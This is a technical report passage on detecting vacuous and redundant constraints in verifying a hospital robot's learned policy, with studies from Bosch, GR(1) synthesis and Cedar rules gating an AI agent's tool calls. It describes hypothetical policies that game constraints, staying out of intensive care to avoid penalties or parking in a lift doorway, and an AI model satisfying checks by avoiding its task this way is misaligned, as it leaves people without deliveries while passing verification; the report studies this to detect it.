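The INVAR line makes the camera's report correct for everything except wheelchairs. If a wheelchair is there, the camera may report any of its four classes. NuSMV now finds the last line false and returns a run with a wheelchair at the lift.

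A policy that gives way only to people will probably fail C9 in the repaired model, because the camera may report the wheelchair as a trolley. This problem did not show up in the original model. The engineers can now retrain the camera software or have the robot give way to everything at the lift.

### Why a trigger can be unreachable

A missing variable or value is one of four common causes. The engineer can usually tell the causes apart by changing the model and repeating the search.

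| Cause | What the search shows |
|---|---|
| Missing variable or value | the trigger stays unreachable even without any assumptions about the environment |
| Assumption that is too strong | the trigger becomes reachable without that assumption |
| Contradictory assumptions | every trigger is unreachable, and even the constraint "false" passes |
| Another party's constraint | the trigger is reachable in the model, but not in runs that satisfy the other constraints |

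C10 requires the robot to be quiet in intensive care at night. If the model assumes that the robot works only from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m., no policy can reach C10's trigger. The search can't show whether that assumption is too strong, so someone has to ask the hospital. If the robot never works at night, C10 has no effect now but will matter if the hospital starts a night service. Two assumptions may also each block the same trigger, so removing only one of them leaves the trigger unreachable.

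Contradictory assumptions leave the model without any runs, so every constraint passes. *Common Pitfalls*, from the smart-contract prover company Certora, gives the example of a rule that requires a number x to differ from itself and then asserts "false". The prover accepts the rule because no x meets the requirement. Real cases are often less obvious because the contradiction tends to come from several requirements combined. Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes appending "assert false" to each rule as a safeguard. If the prover accepts even that, no input reaches the end of the rule. An engineer can do the same with a world model by checking the constraint "false" before any other.

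Assumptions can also contradict each other only at certain moments. Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues (2019) give an example with two timed requirements in *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, and it adapts well to a lift. Suppose the lift doors are assumed to open within 5 seconds of a call and to stay shut for at least 2 seconds after an alarm. If the robot calls the lift and the alarm sounds 4 seconds later with the doors still shut, the doors have to open by second 5 and stay shut until second 6, so the run can't continue. Many model checkers consider only infinite runs and ignore this one, so they don't check what the robot does when an alarm sounds while it is waiting for a slow lift. Checking the constraint "false" doesn't reveal the problem, because the constraint still fails on the model's other runs. The engineer has to search for reachable states with no successor, which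 NuSMV does with its `check_fsm` command.

The fourth cause involves a second constraint. Suppose the infection control team bans the robot from the service lift, and the model has no other route to intensive care. No policy that obeys the ban can then trigger C10. The logical tests can't detect this conflict, because the connection between the lift and intensive care exists only in the model. The engineer can detect it by using the model checker to test whether the trigger stays false in every run that satisfies the other constraints. C10 still differs from C9 in the original model, since a policy that breaks the ban can also violate C10.

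### Blocked requirements in car software

In *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) automated the search for requirements that block each other. In their example, one requirement applies when someone has held a button down for more than 5 seconds, but another states that nobody ever holds it for more than 3, so the first never applies.

They call a requirement vacuous in a set if the other requirements make it equivalent to a simpler one. Each requirement forbids a sequence of phases. In the button example, the first requirement forbids a phase of more than 5 seconds with the button down, followed by more than 10 seconds with an assist function off. Dropping phases from the end, or just the time limit of the last phase, makes a requirement simpler and stricter. Dropping the second phase here leaves "the button is never down for more than 5 seconds". The 3-second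 requirement already implies this, so the part about the assist function has no effect.

Their program turns each requirement into an automaton that records which phases have occurred, and runs all the automata side by side. A requirement is vacuous exactly when no run reaches the last stage before a violation. For C6, the building manager's 5-second limit, that stage is when the alarm has sounded, the robot is still moving and the 5 seconds are not yet up. This test can find problems that the trigger test misses. If the alarm system stopped the robot instantly, the trigger of C6 would still occur, but no run would reach that stage, and the 5-second limit would make no difference.

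Post and colleagues ran the program on ten software components from car projects at Bosch, with between 10 and 81 requirements each. People had already reviewed all the requirements. The program proved that eight components had no vacuous requirements, ran out of memory on one, and found a vacuous requirement in the largest. That requirement applied when the brake was active and the accelerator pedal was at 0. Another requirement gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", but its formal version excluded 0. More than 60 requirements separated the two, which may be why the reviewers missed the problem. Finding and correcting it took about 30 minutes.

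The mistake was an overly strong assumption about the environment, since a driver can take their foot off the pedal. Deleting the vacuous requirement would have removed a correct rule because of an error in a different one.

The component that exhausted the memory had only 10 requirements. Its combined automaton had 2,520 states and 340,326 transitions, while the one for the 81 requirements had 7 states. Some requirements shrink the automaton by ruling out states, but others can make it much larger.

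Langenfeld and colleagues avoid building the combined automaton. They write a program that advances all the separate automata step by step, like the one that Henkel and colleagues use to find redundancy. A program verifier then checks, for each requirement, whether the program can reach the last stage before a violation. They applied this to ten newer sets from Bosch with 1,833 requirements in total:

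| Requirements | Vacuous | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 462, in seven sets of 26 to 107 | 0 | under 8 minutes per set |
| 263 | 6 | 3 h 59 min |
| 407 | 2 | 3 h 58 min |
| 701 | 1 | 4 h 14 min |

The times include a search for timing conflicts like the one with the lift doors, which accounted for about 300 of the tool's roughly 310 findings. Bosch classified 100 of the findings as major, although people had reviewed the requirements several times. The other findings concerned requirements that newer ones had already replaced.

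Only about 0.5% of the requirements were vacuous, all of them in the three largest sets, where a reviewer is least likely to remember every requirement that might block another. Langenfeld and colleagues compare a vacuous requirement to dead code in a program, since removing it wouldn't change what the set means. But they warn that a requirement may be vacuous because of an error in another one, as it was with the pedal.

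### Specifications with assumptions and guarantees

Some specifications include the assumptions about the environment in the formula, so that the system must meet its guarantees only if the assumptions hold. Engineers use this form for *synthesis*, in which a program constructs a controller from the specification. The assumptions together act as a single trigger, which the controller may be able to make false.

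Suppose the specification assumes that the lift always comes eventually, and guarantees that every parcel eventually arrives. If the robot parks in the lift doorway forever, the lift can't move and the assumption is false. The robot then satisfies the specification without delivering anything.

A reachability search won't reveal this. The robot could move out of the doorway at any time, so there is always some continuation in which the lift comes. The engineer has to check whether the robot has a strategy that prevents the lift from coming whatever everyone else does. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, compute such strategies for GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic that allows efficient synthesis. They also find a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. They tested 79 specifications and concluded that the problem is common.

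One remedy is to change what counts as success. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a rule under which the system must meet its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment meets the safety assumptions. A stricter rule forbids the system from ever preventing the environment from meeting the safety assumptions. The parked robot breaks this stricter rule. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to construct controllers that obey it even when the specification would let them break it.

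Inherent vacuity, where part of a formula makes no difference in any system, also depends on what a system controls. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues (2008) test for it much as Dokhanchi and colleagues do, but replace the part with an arbitrary new variable instead of "false". They prove that a formula contains such a part exactly when every system that satisfies the formula does so vacuously.

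For a system with inputs, they count two formulas as equivalent if the same systems can guarantee them. This makes more formulas vacuous. One of their examples requires that at least one of these be true:

- After every busy signal, there is eventually a grant while the signal is off.
- Grants keep happening forever.

The busy signal is an input that may stay on forever, so no system can guarantee the first alternative. A system therefore satisfies the formula exactly when it satisfies the second alternative. A test that doesn't distinguish inputs from outputs misses this, because some runs satisfy only the first alternative.

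Taking inputs into account makes the test much harder. For a given part of a formula, the basic test is PSPACE-complete, like satisfiability, whereas the version with inputs is 2EXPTIME-complete, like realisability, so it can take doubly exponential time.

Fisman and colleagues argue that inherent vacuity is common in practice. They cite an earlier experiment on the specification of a real design, in which 9 of the 17 formulas in one set were redundant. This rate is far higher than those at Bosch, but it comes from a single small set.

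### Constraints that follow from the others and the model

A constraint r is redundant relative to a world model if every run of the model that satisfies the other constraints also satisfies r. Formally, M ∧ (R \ {r}) ⊨ r, where M is the model and R is the whole set of constraints. To check this, the engineer leaves the policy free and uses a model checker to test whether every run satisfies "if all the other constraints hold, r holds".

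Terminology varies. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024) uses "vacuous" for a requirement that the others imply. Its example is a requirement that a whole number x eventually exceed 10,000. Showing that the other requirements imply it requires reasoning about entire executions of the program, because examining any single moment is not enough.

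A constraint with an unreachable trigger follows from the model alone, so this test also flags it as redundant, as it would C9 in the hospital's original model. The engineer should therefore run the trigger test first and repair the model before looking for this kind of redundancy.

Deleting such a constraint can be dangerous even when the model is carefully built. Suppose the hospital's alarm system also sends a radio signal that applies the robot's brake, whatever the policy does. According to the model, the brake reduces the speed by at least 0.25 m/s every second. C1 and C4 together limit the speed to 1.0 m/s, so the robot stops within 4 seconds. C6 allows 5 seconds, so it is redundant relative to the model. But C6 doesn't follow from the model alone, because a robot moving at 2 m/s could take up to 8 seconds to stop.

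Now suppose the radio signal doesn't reach the basement. The policy has to stop the robot there, as C6 requires. If the engineer has deleted C6, the next round of training may produce a policy that keeps driving during a basement alarm. The verifier will report no violation, even after someone corrects the model, because no remaining constraint covers alarms. The engineer also deleted C5, the fire officer's 10-second limit, because C6 implied it. If C6 were still in the set, the verifier would return a counterexample once the model was corrected.

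Fisman and colleagues describe a milder case. Two constraints require an event to keep happening, one in each of two operating modes, and an assumption states that the system is always in one of those modes. A single constraint requiring the event to keep happening would have the same effect. But the writer may prefer to keep both, in case someone later drops the assumption.

As with cost limits, the engineer should record which verdicts depend on the world model, and also on which part of it. For the robot, the record might look like this:

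| Verdict | Depends on | Test again when |
|---|---|---|
| C1 implies C2 | definitions only | someone changes C1, C2 or a definition |
| C9's trigger is unreachable | the list of objects at the lift | someone adds an object |
| C6 follows from C1 and C4 | the radio signal and the brake | the robot's area, the signal or the brake changes |

Recording the margin also helps. C6 stays redundant as long as the signal arrives and the brake reduces the speed by at least 0.2 m/s every second, since 1.0 divided by 5 is 0.2. The verdict still holds if a heavier load lowers the braking rate from 0.25 to 0.22, but not if it lowers the rate to 0.19.

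Some changes to the model require repeating only some of the tests. If a change only adds possible runs, reachable triggers stay reachable, but unreachable triggers may become reachable and redundant constraints may stop being redundant. If a change only removes runs, unreachable triggers stay unreachable and redundant constraints stay redundant, so the engineer has to retest only the reachable triggers and the constraints that were not redundant. The wheelchair repair only adds runs, so the eight triggers that were already reachable do not need retesting.

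## Detecting vacuous passes for a given policy

Now that the world model includes wheelchairs, every trigger in the robot's set can occur under some policy. If a trigger still never occurs, the cause is the policy under test. Suppose the engineers train a policy, and the verifier reports that it satisfies C10, which requires the robot to be quiet in intensive care at night. However, the robot never enters intensive care at night under this policy.

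The intensive-care staff may be happy with that, or their night deliveries may be sitting in a corridor until morning. The verifier reports a pass in both cases, so a person has to look at what the robot does and judge whether that is acceptable. Some tools don't warn the user about a vacuous pass by default. According to *Vacuity*, Certora's prover marks a rule as verified when no run meets the rule's requirements, and the user has to turn on an extra check to detect this.

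### Looking for one run that reaches the trigger

Before trying to prove C10, the engineer can simulate the policy until a run reaches the trigger. One such run shows that the trigger occurs and is also a first test of the constraint. If the robot is noisy at that moment, the run is a counterexample and there is no need to attempt the proof.

Most simulated shifts would test C10 poorly because they would take place by day or include no orders from intensive care. Runs that start at night, with the robot nearby and an order from intensive care waiting, would test it better. Some runs should start in the evening with the robot already inside, because the trigger also becomes true if night begins while the robot is there.

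As with violations of C3, after about 300 independent runs without the trigger, the engineer can be 95% confident that it occurs in at most 1% of runs from these starting conditions. This does not show that it never occurs. If 20 robots each have a 1% chance per night of reaching the trigger, one of them will reach it about every five nights.

Ball and Kupferman name this difference in *Vacuity in Testing* (2008). A pass is *weakly vacuous* if the tests that were run would also have passed a stricter constraint, and *strongly vacuous* if the system would pass the stricter constraint on every possible input. If a pass is weakly vacuous, either it is also strongly vacuous or the engineer needs more tests.

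They also show how to detect weak vacuity with a *monitor*, an automaton that runs alongside the system and gets stuck when the system violates the constraint. The tests pass vacuously if they would still pass with one of the monitor's transitions removed. For example, if no test of C6 includes an alarm, the tests never use the transition to the waiting state. When the monitor is deterministic, the engineer only has to record which transitions the tests use. This takes almost no extra time and gives a list of what the tests left out.

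To prove that the trigger never occurs, the engineer combines the policy with the world model and uses a model checker to test "always not (night and in intensive care)". Suppose this proof succeeds for the robot's policy.

### Complying by staying away

The proof doesn't explain why the robot stays out. To find out, the engineer can look at simulated nights and at how the hospital handles orders from intensive care:

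| What happens at night | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Intensive care places no orders | the rule has no effect until the hospital starts night deliveries |
| The robot brings the order to the door, and a nurse collects it as agreed | the robot complies as intended |
| The order waits until morning | the policy avoids its task |

Training can easily produce the third result. Suppose the policy loses 10 points of reward for making noise in intensive care at night and 1 point for a late delivery. If the robot makes a noise on 20% of its visits, it loses an average of 2 points by going in, compared with 1 point by staying out. A policy that maximises reward will therefore stay out and never violate C10.

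The engineer can test for this by adding a constraint on the task, such as "whenever intensive care places an order at night, the robot delivers it to the bedside within 30 minutes". A policy that leaves orders until morning violates this constraint. To satisfy it, the robot has to enter intensive care whenever there is a night order, so C10 no longer passes vacuously. If the staff prefer to collect orders at the door, the constraint should require delivery there instead, and C10 may still pass vacuously, which is acceptable.

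### Replacing one part of the formula at a time

The most familiar vacuous pass occurs when a constraint's trigger never occurs, but any part of a constraint can make no difference to the result. Beer and colleagues, who verified chip designs at IBM's lab in Haifa, first treated the problem formally in 1997. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, quote the Beer group's experience that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" when engineers first verify a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues added that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% is a share of all specifications, so if any failed, the share among those that passed was higher. The figure is also a rule of thumb from hardware, so it is weak evidence about learned policies.

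Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, generalised the definition of vacuity. A part of a formula *does not affect* the result in a system if the system still satisfies the formula whatever replaces that part. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula has such a part.

Testing every possible replacement would be impossible, but if the part occurs only once, the engineer needs to test only the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. Which one that is depends on the part's *polarity*. A part is positive if it stands under an even number of negations, and the hardest replacement is then "false". It is negative if the number is odd, and the hardest replacement is then "true". The trigger of an if-then statement is negative because "if p then q" means "not p, or q". The algorithm is:

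```
for each part ψ of a constraint φ that the system satisfies:
    if ψ is positive: φ' = φ with "false" in place of ψ
    if ψ is negative: φ' = φ with "true" in place of ψ
    run the model checker on φ'
    if φ' holds: report that ψ does not affect the result
    if φ' fails: keep the counterexample as a witness
```

For "always (request → eventually granted)", the two smallest parts give these checks:

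| Replacement | Stricter formula | If it holds | If it fails, the counterexample contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| false for "granted" | always not request | nobody ever sends a request | a request, followed by a grant |
| true for "request" | always eventually granted | grants keep coming, with or without requests | a last grant, with no request after it |

The counterexamples are useful because the system has already passed the original constraint. A run that violates "always not request" contains a request, and since the run satisfies the original constraint, a grant must follow. Whoever submitted the constraint can inspect this run as an example of the system satisfying it non-vacuously.

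Each of these runs exercises only one part. To find a witness that exercises both, the engineer can check whether every run satisfies at least one of the two stricter formulas. If the check fails, the counterexample violates both formulas. It might contain one request, one grant and then nothing. There may be no run that violates both, even if each formula fails separately.

C10 has three smallest parts. In NuSMV, the original constraint and the three checks are:

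```
LTLSPEC G ((night & in_icu) -> quiet)   -- C10
LTLSPEC G !(night & in_icu)             -- "false" for quiet
LTLSPEC G (in_icu -> quiet)             -- "true" for night
LTLSPEC G (night -> quiet)              -- "true" for in_icu
```

The first two formulas hold for the policy that stays out. The third fails if the robot beeps in intensive care by day, and the fourth fails if it beeps in the corridors at night. The pass is therefore vacuous, and "quiet" is the part that makes it so. It doesn't matter whether this robot is quiet in intensive care at night, because it is never there.

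Deadlines need a different kind of replacement. *Timed Vacuity* extends the idea to real-time logic and focuses on the time bounds in a constraint. For C5, the fire officer's 10-second limit, the engineer could shorten the deadline to 5 seconds and check again. Every policy that satisfies C6 will still pass, so the extra 5 seconds make no difference. This check finds the same redundancy that the solver had already found without a policy.

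### What a thorough check costs and finds

Replacing a part never makes the formula longer, so in theory each extra check is no harder than the original one. Only the smallest parts need to be replaced, because replacing a larger part makes the formula at least as strict. If C10 still holds with "true" in place of the whole trigger, the robot is always quiet, so C10 must also hold with "true" in place of "night" alone. C10 therefore needs four checks instead of one. Vacuity checking for linear temporal logic stays in PSPACE, like model checking.

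*Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi, 2002) showed that detecting vacuous passes can take much less time than checking each stricter version of a formula separately. The paper uses CTL, a temporal logic that can distinguish between what happens in every possible future and what happens in at least one. Its program evaluates the original formula and all the stricter versions together, starting with the smallest parts. The versions differ in only one place, so they can share much of the work. Any state that satisfies a stricter version also satisfies the original, so the result for one limits the possible results for the other. In most cases the vacuity check took about as long as ordinary model checking, and occasionally it took less. In the worst case, the work still grows with the square of the formula's length.

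The experiments covered 588 formulas on 88 models, including circuits, communication protocols and puzzles. Of the 470 formulas that held, 100 (21%) held vacuously. The earlier method of Beer and colleagues, which replaces only one part of each formula, applied to 411 of the 588 and flagged 34 as vacuous. Vacuous passes were very unevenly spread across the models. For one model with 11 formulas, 128 of the 167 stricter versions of those formulas held, while for another with 33 formulas, none of the 300 held.

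One of the models, a circuit that multiplies numbers, had problems that a test of triggers alone can miss. One formula required the output to be valid if a computation starts with two valid inputs. This trigger does occur, and the earlier method reported no problem, but 20 of the formula's 24 replacements passed. Purandare and Somenzi looked into why and found an input signal that the model of the environment never set and an overflow that could make part of the result wrong. They also found that the output is always valid, whatever the inputs, so the formula could be stricter.

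In another case the vacuous passes revealed no real problem. A rule for diners at a round table requires that no two neighbours hold the same chopstick. The formula describes each diner as holding the left chopstick, the right one or both, and the vacuity check finds that a shorter formula about individual chopsticks would do. The two formulas are equivalent, so rewriting the rule would not improve the verification. Purandare and Somenzi consider such results acceptable given the problems that the check finds elsewhere.

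### Parts that occur more than once

The replacement rule depends on each part having one polarity. The constraint "always (locked → next locked)" requires a robot to stay locked once it is locked. Its first "locked" is negative and its second is positive. The engineer can still replace each one separately, but may want to know whether "locked" as a whole makes any difference. That requires changing both at once, and then neither "true" nor "false" is the hardest replacement. The formula always holds with either value in both places, so a test with only these two values would report a vacuous pass in every system.

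The original definition allows any formula as a replacement, which causes a different problem. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out that the answer for a constraint of this form can change when someone adds an unrelated variable to the model. Suppose the model describes a robot that is locked from the start, and nothing in the model ever changes. Every formula about this model then has the same value at every moment, so every replacement passes and "locked" seems to have no effect. If someone adds a clock that alternates between 0 and 1, replacing "locked" with "the clock shows 1" makes the constraint fail, so "locked" now has an effect even though the robot behaves as before.

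Armoni and colleagues solved this in 2003 with *trace vacuity*. They replace the part with a new variable x, which can be true or false at each moment. The part has no effect only if every run satisfies the formula for every pattern of x, written ∀x. φ[ψ ← x], where φ[ψ ← x] is the formula φ with x in place of ψ. For the locking rule, a pattern in which x is true and then false violates the formula, so "locked" has an effect with or without the clock.

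This is easy to run in a model checker. The engineer declares x as a variable with no rules attached and checks the new formula once. For the ward staff's C11, the formula is "always (x → eventually (served or x))". It holds for every pattern of x, so in any system, the request doesn't affect whether C11 holds. This agrees with the earlier finding that no run can violate C11.

Gurfinkel and Chechik found that trace vacuity has a similar weakness when formulas can refer to different possible futures. One of their example formulas states that p is either true in every possible next state or false in all of them. Let p be "the lift light is on", and suppose the model has only one next state. Any replacement x for p is either true or false in that state, so the formula always holds and p has no effect. Splitting that state into two identical copies gives a model that no temporal formula about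 the original variables can distinguish from the old one. But x can now be true in one copy and false in the other, which violates the formula.

Their definition, *bisimulation vacuity*, avoids this by testing the replacement in every model whose behaviour matches the original step by step. Checking it is computationally hard in general: EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*, a more expressive logic that includes both CTL and linear temporal logic. But for formulas that only concern all runs, the check reduces to ordinary model checking. Bisimulation vacuity also gives the same answers as trace vacuity for linear temporal logic, and as the simple replacement rule for a part that occurs once. All the robot's constraints concern every run, so the engineer needs only the simple rule and, for repeated parts, the free variable x.

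*Semantic Vacuity* (Petric Maretic, Torabi Dasthi and Basin, 2015) notes that no definition of vacuity is universally accepted and that existing definitions can give different answers for two equivalent formulas. For example, C7 and C8 are equivalent, but if a policy never unlocks the robot, a search for missing triggers flags only C8.

### Vacuous passes that nobody minds

Some vacuous passes are harmless. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* (2013), discuss the rule that whenever a car approaches a traffic light, the light eventually turns green. Many lights turn green periodically whether or not a car is waiting. The rule then holds with "true" in place of "car", so the pass is vacuous, but this causes drivers no problem. The rule could be stricter for this light, but people often write one set of rules for many kinds of light. Similarly, a robot that regularly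 backs away from the lift satisfies C9 whether or not a wheelchair is there.

If most reports are like this, engineers stop reading them. Ben-David and Kupferman write that some tools report only particular kinds of vacuity because designers complained.

Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah, in *Temporal antecedent failure* (2007), propose reporting only triggers that never occur, including triggers that consist of several events over time. Suppose a rule applies when the alarm sounds, the robot stops and the alarm then ends. If alarms in the model never end, the first two events occur but the trigger as a whole does not. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the formula. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that derives the result from the automaton built for the original constraint and also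 explains the cause, with a negligible increase in running time.

C10 suggests that "always" may be too strong for learned policies. If a nurse collects each order at the door as agreed, the trigger never occurs, even though the model, environment and formula can all be correct. The missing trigger is still worth reporting because someone has to decide whether staying away is acceptable.

Ben-David and Kupferman keep all the results and rank them instead. They imagine a random run in which each yes-or-no variable is true with probability ½ at every moment. They then calculate the probability that such a run satisfies the stricter formula. If the probability is low, it is surprising that the system satisfies the formula, and the result goes near the top of the list. For C9, the two stricter formulas are:

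- "A wheelchair is never at the lift" has probability 0, because in an endless random run one will appear sooner or later.
- "The robot keeps giving way forever" has probability 1, for the same reason.

The ranking therefore correctly puts the missing wheelchair first. Calculating the exact probability is PSPACE-complete, but Ben-David and Kupferman's estimate takes time proportional to the length of the formula. It treats the formula's parts as independent, so it gives "p or not p" a probability of ¾ instead of 1. Ben-David and Kupferman consider such errors mostly helpful because the errors draw attention to oddly written formulas.

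The method works less well for C10. Any formula that requires "always" of a condition that can fail at a single moment has probability 0, so every stricter version of C10 gets the same rank. For such cases, Ben-David and Kupferman drop the "always" and calculate the probability for one moment:

| Formula for one moment | Probability |
|---|---|
| C10 itself: (night and in intensive care) → quiet | 7/8 |
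| not (night and in intensive care) | 3/4 |
| in intensive care → quiet | 3/4 |
| night → quiet | 3/4 |
| quiet | 1/2 |

The three smallest replacements are still tied. The last row, which results from replacing the whole trigger, has the lowest probability. By this measure, a robot that is always quiet is more suspicious than one that never visits intensive care at night. Most of the robot's constraints concern single moments, so the engineer would do better to list missing triggers first and use the ranking for constraints like C9.

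The remaining results are still worth checking, because a policy that does nothing can produce them. Suppose a policy never moves the robot. People still walk past it and alarms still sound, so the triggers of C1 and C6 occur and a search for missing triggers flags neither constraint. But both constraints still hold when their triggers are replaced with "true", because the robot's speed is always at most 0.5 m/s and it has always stopped. Each result alone looks as harmless as the one for the traffic light, but C1, C2, C4, C5 and C6 would all hold with their triggers replaced, which should make an engineer suspicious. A slow robot that keeps moving would give the same result for the three speed limits, but not for the two alarm rules.

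None of the twelve constraints rules out this policy for failing to make a delivery. C11 was probably meant to, but as written it can't fail. A set of only prohibitions and conditional requirements will often allow a robot to stand still, so at least one constraint should require the robot to do its job.

### When the policy is a neural network

For a small policy, a model checker can examine every reachable state. For a large neural network, that is usually impossible, and the engineer has to rely on partial checks. Simulation and bounded search, which covers all runs up to some number of steps k, can miss states that the policy reaches. Other verifiers *over-approximate*, which means that they calculate a set containing every state the policy can reach and probably some that it can't. The results mean different things:

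| Check | If it finds the trigger | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the trigger occurs | the trigger may still occur |
| Bounded search | the trigger occurs | the trigger doesn't occur within k steps |
| Over-approximation | the trigger may or may not occur | the trigger never occurs |

The first two checks can prove that a trigger occurs, and the third can prove that it doesn't. If none of them settles the question, the engineer should record the result as unknown rather than count the constraint as vacuous or properly tested.

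These conclusions assume that the checks run the actual network in the world model. The result of a bounded search also depends on its starting states. With one-second steps, a search of 3,600 steps covers one hour, so a search that starts at noon can't reach the trigger of C10 under any policy. When a solver proves the constraint up to the bound, its proof may make some of the replacement checks unnecessary, because any part of the constraint that the proof never uses has no effect within the bound.

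The replacement algorithm also works with an over-approximation, but a failed check no longer gives a reliable witness. If the stricter formula holds for the larger set of runs, it also holds for the policy's own runs, and the pass is vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample may be a run that the policy never produces. The engineer can replay the counterexample by giving the network the state at each step and comparing the network's action with the recorded one. If the actions match at every step and the world model allows each transition, the witness is genuine.

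Sometimes an engineer can check a single decision instead of searching through whole runs. Suppose intensive care has only one door. The engineer can use a network verifier to prove that, for every input that represents being at the door at night, the network never outputs a command to go in. This is the same kind of query as proving that it never drives forward toward an obstacle. The proof shows that the robot never enters at night, provided that the inputs correctly indicate the time and place. It doesn't show that C10's trigger never occurs, because the robot may enter in the evening and still be there when night begins. The engineer has to rule that out separately, which may be harder because it involves many steps.

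Another option is to leave a network out of the model and use assumptions about its output instead, but these assumptions can themselves cause vacuous passes. *Static coverage in deductive software verification*, a paper from Amazon, gives a small example of how sensible-looking assumptions can become contradictory. A search function is assumed to return a position strictly between a given beginning and end, and a program calls it with 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so no run gets past the call, and a verifier can prove anything about what follows. In the example, it can prove that a list containing only 42 and 43 has 45 at the returned position.

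The same could happen with the robot's camera. If the engineer assumes that it always reports an object between the robot and the lift doors, no run can continue once the robot reaches the doors, so C9 would pass just where it matters. As with the slow lift and the alarm, the engineer can find this contradiction by searching for reachable states with no successor.

Further training can change which triggers the policy encounters, so the engineer should save the starting conditions of every witness and rerun the quick test on the new network. If a trigger no longer occurs, the policy may have learned to avoid the situation instead of handling it.

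## Checking rules on an AI agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts mostly by calling tools, such as those that pay refunds or write to medical records. Engineers can put a gate between the agent and its tools to check each call against written rules before it goes through. A *tool-call rule* permits or forbids calls that meet some condition. Vendors usually call these rules "policies", but in this report "policy" still means the language model, which decides what calls to attempt.

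Checking the rules doesn't require a model of the agent. Most rules depend only on the call and a few facts that come with it, so a solver can check them against every possible call, just as it checked constraints like C1 against every possible moment. It finds the same two faults, rules that follow from others and rules that never apply.

### How Cedar Analysis works

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, an open-source language for such rules. Each rule is a *permit* or a *forbid*, with a condition on the user, the action, the resource and any other data in the request. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit matches it and no forbid does, and denies every other request.

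AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source toolkit for checking these rules, and Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes how such checks work in detail:

1. The developer supplies the rules and a schema, which lists the types of users, actions and resources and the data that each request contains.
2. A compiler turns each rule into a formula that is true for exactly the requests that the rule matches.
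3. The tool combines these into one formula for the whole set, which is true if at least one permit matches and no forbid does.
4. It adds facts that hold in any valid system, for example that a category of resources can't contain itself. These serve the same purpose as the robot's definitions.
5. An SMT solver looks for a request that makes the resulting query true.
6. If there is one, the tool converts the solver's answer into a concrete request that the developer can read.

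Torlak's example is an online learning platform with a single permit rule, which lets every user take introductory computer science courses. To check whether the rules deny everything, the tool looks for a request that they allow. The solver finds one in which a user called Alice takes a course called "Lean 101". The solver's raw answer also includes a category that contains itself, because the query ruled this out only for the category named in the rule. In the last step, the tool repairs the answer to produce a valid request that Cedar would allow.

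Torlak used Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, to prove that the translation, the added facts and the conversion of answers are correct. If the tool reports that no such request exists, then none exists, and if it returns a request, Cedar would treat that request as reported. Both guarantees assume that the solver, which the proofs don't cover, is correct. The proofs also exposed bugs during development in how the compiler simplified formulas and handled errors.

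On eight example applications, each Cedar query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the checks found possible mistakes in three of the applications. The analyses of timed requirements took minutes or hours because they had to consider whole runs, whereas a Cedar query concerns only one request and the language has no loops.

### Three faults in the rules for a refund tool

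AWS lists four problems that the toolkit reports within a set of rules. The following rules for a refund tool contain three of them:

```
// R1: refunds under $500
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };

// R2: refunds under $200 for Gold customers
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { principal.tier == "Gold" && context.amount < 200 };

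// R3: refunds under $1,000 for Gold and Platinum customers
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { principal.tier == "Gold" && principal.tier == "Platinum"
       && context.amount < 1000 };

// R4: refunds for faulty goods after 90 days
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.faulty && context.orderAgeDays > 90 };

// R5: no refunds after 90 days
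forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.orderAgeDays > 90 };
```

If R1 stands for the condition of the first rule, and so on, the four checks amount to these queries:

| Problem | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowed permit | R2 ∧ ¬R1 | unsatisfiable, so R2 adds nothing to R1 |
| Impossible condition | R3 | unsatisfiable, so R3 never applies |
| Permit overridden by a forbid | R4 ∧ ¬R5 | unsatisfiable, so R5 cancels R4 |
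| Complete denial | (R1 ∨ R2 ∨ R3 ∨ R4) ∧ ¬R5 | satisfiable, e.g. $100 for a ten-day-old order |

R3 never applies because a customer has only one tier. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the same mistake as an example and explains that the writer meant "or". Deleting R3 would change nothing today, but Gold and Platinum customers would still not get the larger refunds intended for them.

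The writer of R4 probably wanted an exception to R5. In Cedar, a forbid overrides any permit, whatever the order of the rules, so the exception has to go into R5 itself, as "unless the goods are faulty".

It's best to test for impossible conditions first, for the same reason that a consistency check comes before a redundancy check. No request matches R3, so R3 ∧ ¬R1 and R3 ∧ ¬R5 are unsatisfiable too. R3 therefore also looks shadowed by R1 and overridden by R5, but neither explanation would help anyone correct it.

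A stricter constraint makes a looser one redundant, as with speed limits. Permits work the other way, because a broader permit already allows everything a narrower one does, so R1 makes R2 redundant. Forbid rules behave like constraints. For example, a rule forbidding refunds after 60 days would make R5 redundant.

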